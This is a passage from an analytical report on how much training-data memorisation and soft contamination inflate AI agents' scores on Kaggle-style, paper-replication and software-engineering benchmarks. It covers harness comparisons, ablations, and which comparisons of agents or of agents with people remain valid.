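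To measure score inflation, BioStudyBench would need a second group of equally hard tasks, drawn from papers that use similar data sources but were published before the models' cutoffs. Even then, the scores with data could show little inflation, because GPT-6 Astra passed 94.7% of the new tasks and memorization could add at most about 5 points on equally hard older ones. The scores without data could show more, but a comparison with 25 tasks in each group would reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more.

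The researchers would also have to change how they select tasks. They had GPT-6 Sol guess the findings first and gave lower priority to papers whose findings it got right. This removes easily guessed questions from new papers, but with older papers it would also remove findings the model remembered, which would hide the inflation the comparison was supposed to measure.

Repeating the question-only experiment on older papers would be much easier and would not require running any agents. The 83% figure is based on 1,673 findings. With the same number of findings from papers published before the cutoff, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 4 points. This would measure how well the model recalls findings, but not how much that recall raises an agent's score when the agent also has the data.

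### Tests that researchers have run only on Kaggle tasks

For Kaggle tasks, researchers have compared scores with familiarity, disguised the task descriptions, and checked an agent's code against 1,350 public solutions. None of the replication studies discussed here reports any of these tests. Researchers could hardly disguise a reimplementation task, because the paper is the task description and an agent has to read about a method to implement it.

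Comparing the agents' code with the authors' code would be straightforward, because the main PaperBench experiment covered 360 attempts (six models, 20 papers and three runs per paper) and nearly all of the papers have a public repository. The most useful matches would be choices that appear in the authors' code but not in the paper, such as an unusual default setting. An agent that repeatedly made the same undocumented choices would probably be remembering the authors' code.

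Replication benchmarks also let researchers compare agents' scores on papers with and without public code, a comparison that finished Kaggle competitions rarely allow. Choosing both groups from the same conference would keep the dates similar. Seo and colleagues found links to code in the abstracts of only 19.5% of papers at the three 2024 conferences. This count misses code linked elsewhere, but many papers probably have no public code for a model to memorize. Authors who share their code may also write clearer papers, so researchers would need to run a model trained before the conference on both groups to measure the effect of that difference.

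## Why the measured effect may be small, and when it could grow

No test on Kaggle tasks has clearly shown that memorization raised an agent's score. The main explanation is that poor execution limited the agents in those tests more than lack of knowledge did. GPT-4o often failed to turn a plan into a working submission, so remembering a better plan would not have helped it much. On other benchmarks, where the answer is short or the grading depends on an arbitrary detail, training on the test material has raised scores by 8 points or more. Agents in 2026 execute far better than GPT-4o did, which could make memorization either more or less useful to them.

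### One model in three harnesses

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in AIDE, which its developers designed for Kaggle competitions, and in two general-purpose harnesses, MLAB and OpenHands. Because the model was the same in all three, what it had memorized was also the same.

| Harness | Valid submission | Beat the median entrant | Won a medal | Medals per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 2% |
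| OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% | 8% |
| AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 16% |

The MLAB and OpenHands results come from only three seeds, and MLAB's 0.8% is about two medals in 225 attempts. Even so, the gap between MLAB and AIDE is far too large to be due to chance.

Invalid submissions explain little of that gap. If MLAB had produced valid submissions as often as AIDE, and its own number of medals per valid submission had stayed the same, its medal rate would have been about 1%. Persistence probably mattered more. MLAB and OpenHands often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes, although their instructions were to keep improving for the full 24 hours. AIDE prompts the model for improvements until time runs out or the model has produced 500 versions. MLAB also tended to open files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window. In all three harnesses, agents ran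 commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk and ended the run.

Invalid submissions matter more when comparing models. With AIDE, o1-preview made a valid submission in 82.8% of attempts and won medals in 16.9%. If GPT-4o had matched that share of valid submissions and still won medals with 16% of them, its medal rate would have been about 13%, closing more than half the gap between the two models. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o's failures were probably concentrated in harder competitions. In 2025, Kulibaba and colleagues similarly identified the share of valid submissions as the main influence on the scores of the five systems they compared.

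Repeated attempts also point to execution. Chan and colleagues estimated the chance of winning at least one medal in *k* attempts at a competition, given *c* medals in *n* seeds:

*chance of a medal in k attempts = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* seeds from *n*. If an agent wins a medal in 2 of 16 seeds, its estimated chance of at least one medal is 12.5% with one attempt and 77% with eight. Averaged over all 75 competitions, o1-preview's rate doubled from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. The model had the same knowledge in every attempt, so in many competitions it had enough knowledge to win a medal but usually didn't. Some of this variation could come from memory itself, because a model may reproduce a memorized fact in one attempt but not in another. GPT-4o's medal rate also rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when its time limit was raised to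 100 hours per competition.

Taking away the graphics processor made no measurable difference to how often GPT-4o won medals, which was 9.1% of attempts without one (standard error 1.0). If it had been winning by rebuilding the top entrants' large neural networks, it should have won fewer medals without the processor. Its medals more likely came from methods that need less computation, which it could have known as general expertise.

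### What the harness comparison leaves open

These results show that execution matters, but the comparison cannot measure the effect of memory because it varies the harness while holding memory constant. AIDE may even make better use of memory, since each of up to 500 versions gives the model another chance to recall something. If so, part of the rise from 0.8% to 8.7% could come from medals that depended on memorized material.

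Poor execution also does not necessarily reduce the share of medals that come from memory. Suppose half of an agent's attempts crash, whether the approach is recalled or worked out. Crashes then halve both the agent's medal rate and the number of percentage points that memory adds to it, but memory still accounts for the same share of the medals. That share would shrink only if recalled approaches failed more often than others. This is plausible, because winning solutions tend to be complicated, and Chan and colleagues found that agents did well with standard methods but struggled to debug problems and recover from mistakes.

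*AgentGA* compares several systems on 16 tabular-data competitions graded by Kaggle. One of them, AutoGluon, automatically trains and combines standard models without a language model, so it has no memory of Kaggle. It beat 57.9% of human teams on average, while AIDE with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash beat 57.6%. A system can therefore reach AIDE's average without remembering anything about these competitions.

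AIDE could still have reached its result partly through memory, because it and AutoGluon did well on different competitions. In a competition on predicting bicycle rentals, AIDE beat 92% of teams and AutoGluon beat 9%. In another on house prices, AIDE beat 80% and AutoGluon beat 97%. Memory might have helped AIDE in some competitions while weaker engineering lowered its rank in others. But a model's knowledge did not guarantee success in the bicycle competition. With the same DeepSeek model, a single long-running agent beat only 11% of teams there, while the full *AgentGA* system, which launches many fresh agents and passes on the best work, beat 93%.

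### What public ideas are worth to an agent

A more direct approach is to take public ideas away from an agent and see how much its score falls. KompeteAI, the agent from Kulibaba and colleagues, can retrieve ideas from research papers and from winning solutions to similar Kaggle competitions, and it does so when it expects outside knowledge to help. The researchers removed this component and two others, one at a time, and reran the agent on Kompete-bench. The scores are percentages of human entrants beaten, not medal rates:

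| Version of KompeteAI | Older competitions | Newer competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.6% | 14.0% |
| Without retrieval | 45.1% | 11.6% |
| Without early score prediction | 41.6% | 7.4% |
| Without merging of solutions | 38.5% | 9.5% |

This agent gained more from testing and combining ideas than from access to new ones. Removing retrieval lowered its score by about 2.5 points in each group, and removing either merging or score prediction lowered it more. Merging combines the best parts of two solutions. Score prediction estimates from a short training run whether a solution is worth finishing, and without it the agent completed about 4 rounds of improvement in its six hours instead of 12.

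Kulibaba and colleagues stress that retrieval mattered relatively more in the newer competitions, where removing it lowered the score by 17%, compared with 5% in the older ones. But the data are too noisy to support much interpretation. With three runs per version, the 95% interval around each drop extends about 3 points either way, so either drop could be zero.

The 2.5-point figure is also only a rough guide to how much memory helps. The researchers blocked retrieval of solutions to the competition being tested, so they measured how much ideas from other work help. A write-up of the winning entry in the same competition could help far more. The underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had also presumably trained on much of the same public material and still had whatever it had memorized when retrieval was off, so the drop reflects only what retrieval added to that knowledge. But a model may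 have memorized only parts of a write-up, which could help less than retrieving the full text.

Advice also helps much more in some experiments than in others. The lessons that Jin and colleagues drew from other competitions had a much larger effect than KompeteAI's retrieval, although on a different measure.

### Benchmarks where contamination clearly raised scores

Deliberately training models on test items can raise their scores substantially. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked answers, to the training data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised its average score on those benchmarks from 38.4% to 47.2%.

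A gain like this can combine memory of particular questions with practice at that type of question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, separated the two by training the open model Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and testing it on both halves. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accuracy rose by 16.6 points on the exercises in the training data and by 2.4 points on the others, so most of the gain on the training exercises was score inflation. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% on both halves. The model had got better at MuSR problems in general, and having seen a particular problem helped almost no further.

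A model that remembers the answer has little left to do in these benchmarks, but a Kaggle agent that remembers a winning approach still has to do most of the work.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, shows that memorization can affect scores in agentic work too. Each task gives an agent a repository and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check the agent's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company concluded that further gains "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time."

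The company had two reasons: flawed tasks and contamination. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if the agent gives that function another name. As for contamination, every frontier model that the company examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks.

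These problems reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the missing detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the software had gained this parameter around that version. Some of the 31 successes may have been good guesses, but if memorization accounted for all of them, it added 6.2 points to the model's score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. OpenAI does not estimate the total inflation.

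Kaggle's grading rarely requires such specific details. Any method that predicts well scores well, regardless of how the agent names its functions. The closest equivalents are competitions where a medal depends on an accidental data leak or an unusual trick. A model that had memorized the leak could win a medal that careful engineering would not earn.

Using public repositories does not create the same problem if the tasks are new. For *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 284 new tasks for 18 public repositories. For the two types of task that involve changing code, they compared agents' submissions with the reference solutions and found no clear sign of memorization. Models had probably trained on the repositories, but nobody had published solutions to the tasks.

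### Near-equivalents of test items

Models can score higher after training on near-equivalents of test items, not only on exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues call this soft contamination. The near-equivalents are worded differently but pose the same underlying problem, so a model that learns to solve one can also solve the test item. For example, two programming exercises might both ask for a function that flattens nested lists without sharing a sentence.

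The researchers searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a 1% sample of the earlier data. They found near-equivalents of every MBPP exercise and of 76% of the Codeforces problems in their test set. Standard filters look for shared strings of text or code, and the best one removed only 6.5% of these matching pairs.

In their main experiment, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples were near-equivalents of any given MBPP exercise, and reproduced that rate for MuSR. They wrote four near-equivalents for each of 125 MuSR problems and mixed these 500 examples with 9,500 unrelated ones. They then trained three models on the mixture and compared them with copies trained on 10,000 unrelated examples. The table gives the difference in accuracy after ten passes through the data:

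| Model | Problems with near-equivalents in training | Other MuSR problems |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.9 points | +11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.2 points | +9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.3 points | +11.4 points |

Most of the gain also appeared on MuSR problems with no near-equivalents in the training data. The remaining 3 to 6 points depended on having seen a version of the particular problem. The larger part falls between score inflation and general expertise, because it does not come from material about the problem being tested but may not extend far beyond MuSR. Olmo's score on another set of detective stories did not improve, though this is weak evidence because the model scored close to chance with or without the extra training.

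The size of the effect may differ in other settings. The researchers covered 125 problems at once, so near-equivalents made up 5% of the training examples, and the models saw each one ten times. Olmo showed no difference on the other MuSR problems after five passes, and part of its later gain came from a fall in the comparison copy's score. In a separate logic-puzzle experiment, near-equivalents barely helped, and one heavily altered set lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

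Many Kaggle competitions are nearly equivalent to one another. MLE-bench includes two competitions on plant diseases, from 2020 and 2021, and two on converting written text to its spoken form, one in English and one in Russian. A model trained on the winning solution to one could apply that solution to the other. Comparing the agent's code with notebooks from the same competition would not reveal this, and a time-split comparison could miss it too.

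### Would a stronger agent gain more from memory?

The GPT-4o result may not hold for 2026 agents. In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments, GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5% of attempts in their minimal harness. An agent this capable can carry out complicated plans, so a recalled strategy that GPT-4o would have failed to implement could now win a medal. But such an agent can also run dozens of experiments and find a good strategy without remembering one.

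A simple model shows how these effects interact. Let *recall* be the chance that the language model remembers an approach good enough for a medal, *discovery* the chance that the agent would work one out anyway, and *execution* the chance that it carries out such an approach successfully. If these are independent:

*medal rate = execution × [discovery + recall × (1 − discovery)]*

*inflation = execution × recall × (1 − discovery)*

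The figures below are invented:

| Agent | Execution | Recall | Discovery | Medal rate without memory | Medal rate with memory | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 10% | 20% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 2.4 points |
| Better execution | 90% | 10% | 20% | 18.0% | 25.2% | 7.2 points |
| Better execution and discovery | 90% | 10% | 65% | 58.5% | 61.7% | 3.2 points |
| Better at all three | 90% | 30% | 65% | 58.5% | 68.0% | 9.5 points |

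The weak agent has a medal rate close to GPT-4o's, and its inflation of 2.4 points is small enough that the experiment with disguised descriptions could have missed it. Inflation triples if only execution improves, then falls by more than half if the agent also gets better at finding its own solutions. It grows again if newer models remember more. These estimates use the simplifying assumption that remembering a solution is independent of being able to find it. Memory would matter less if models mostly remembered solutions to easy competitions, and more if they remembered tricks that agents rarely discover through experiments.

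There is some evidence that discovery has improved. Brilliantov and colleagues also tested their agent on NatureBench, which has 40 research tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals. Based on the best submission from each run, the agent surpassed the published result on 22% of tasks with GLM 5.2 and 27% with Kimi K3. Remembering a paper's method would help an agent match the published result, but the agent would have to add something to surpass it.

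Recall may have increased too. Newer models have later training cutoffs, and MLE-bench has been public since 2024, so their training data may include discussion of the benchmark as well as of the competitions. Brilliantov and colleagues call MLE-bench a plausible target for contamination. They also describe a growing line of work that trains models specifically on machine learning engineering. If the practice tasks resemble Kaggle competitions, this training could be a form of soft contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues did not study such practice tasks, but they expect near-equivalents to be more common in the training data of commercial models than in Olmo's, partly because developers now produce rephrased examples on a large scale.

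Agents still make mistakes in execution, so one can remember a winning method, implement it correctly and then submit something else. In one of Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments on 14 hard competitions, three copies of the agent that worked in parallel and exchanged messages won medals in 33.3% of attempts, compared with 55.7% for a single agent. The rate would have been 53.0% if they had always chosen their best submission, so most of the gap came from choosing the wrong one.

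The GPT-4o result is weak evidence of how much memorization inflates current agents' scores, in either direction. Memorization probably accounts for a smaller share of a 60% medal rate than it could have of GPT-4o's 8.7%, because an agent that wins medals that often must be finding many solutions itself. But the inflation could easily be larger in percentage points.

### Which comparisons survive inflation

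Comparing harnesses that run the same model is the safest use of a contaminated benchmark, because the model has memorized the same material in each. If a second harness doubles the weak agent's execution from 30% to 60%, the medal rate rises from 8.4% to 16.8% with memory, and from 6% to 12% without it. Memory widens the gap from 6 points to 8.4, but the medal rate doubles either way. For the same reason, memorization does not undermine Chan and colleagues' finding that more time and more attempts help.

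The protection fails if only one harness lets the agent look up solutions, and it weakens if only one prompts the model to recall past competitions.

*AgentGA* reports that its system beat AIDE by 13.5 points and AutoGluon by 13.2 points. Memorization is unlikely to explain the lead over AIDE, because both systems used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It could explain part of the lead over AutoGluon, which has no language model and so could not have memorized anything about the competitions.

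Comparisons between language models are riskier, even in the same harness, because the models have different training data and cutoffs. A small lead may reflect greater exposure to the benchmark. The harness can also affect the ranking. Raghavendra and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 43.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 41.9% when each ran in its developer's harness, but 38.0% and 38.9% respectively in a shared minimal harness. Both gaps are within the margin of error, so neither ranking is reliable. A large lead is harder to attribute to memorization, particularly if the weaker model has the later cutoff.

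Comparisons with people are the most vulnerable to memorization, because remembering published solutions can raise only the agent's score. Chan and colleagues note that o1-preview won an average of seven gold medals per pass through MLE-bench, and that a person needs five to become a Kaggle Grandmaster. They caution, among other things, that some of the competitions did not award medals. Memorization is another reason for caution, because the agent would fall short of five if memorization accounted for three of its seven medals.
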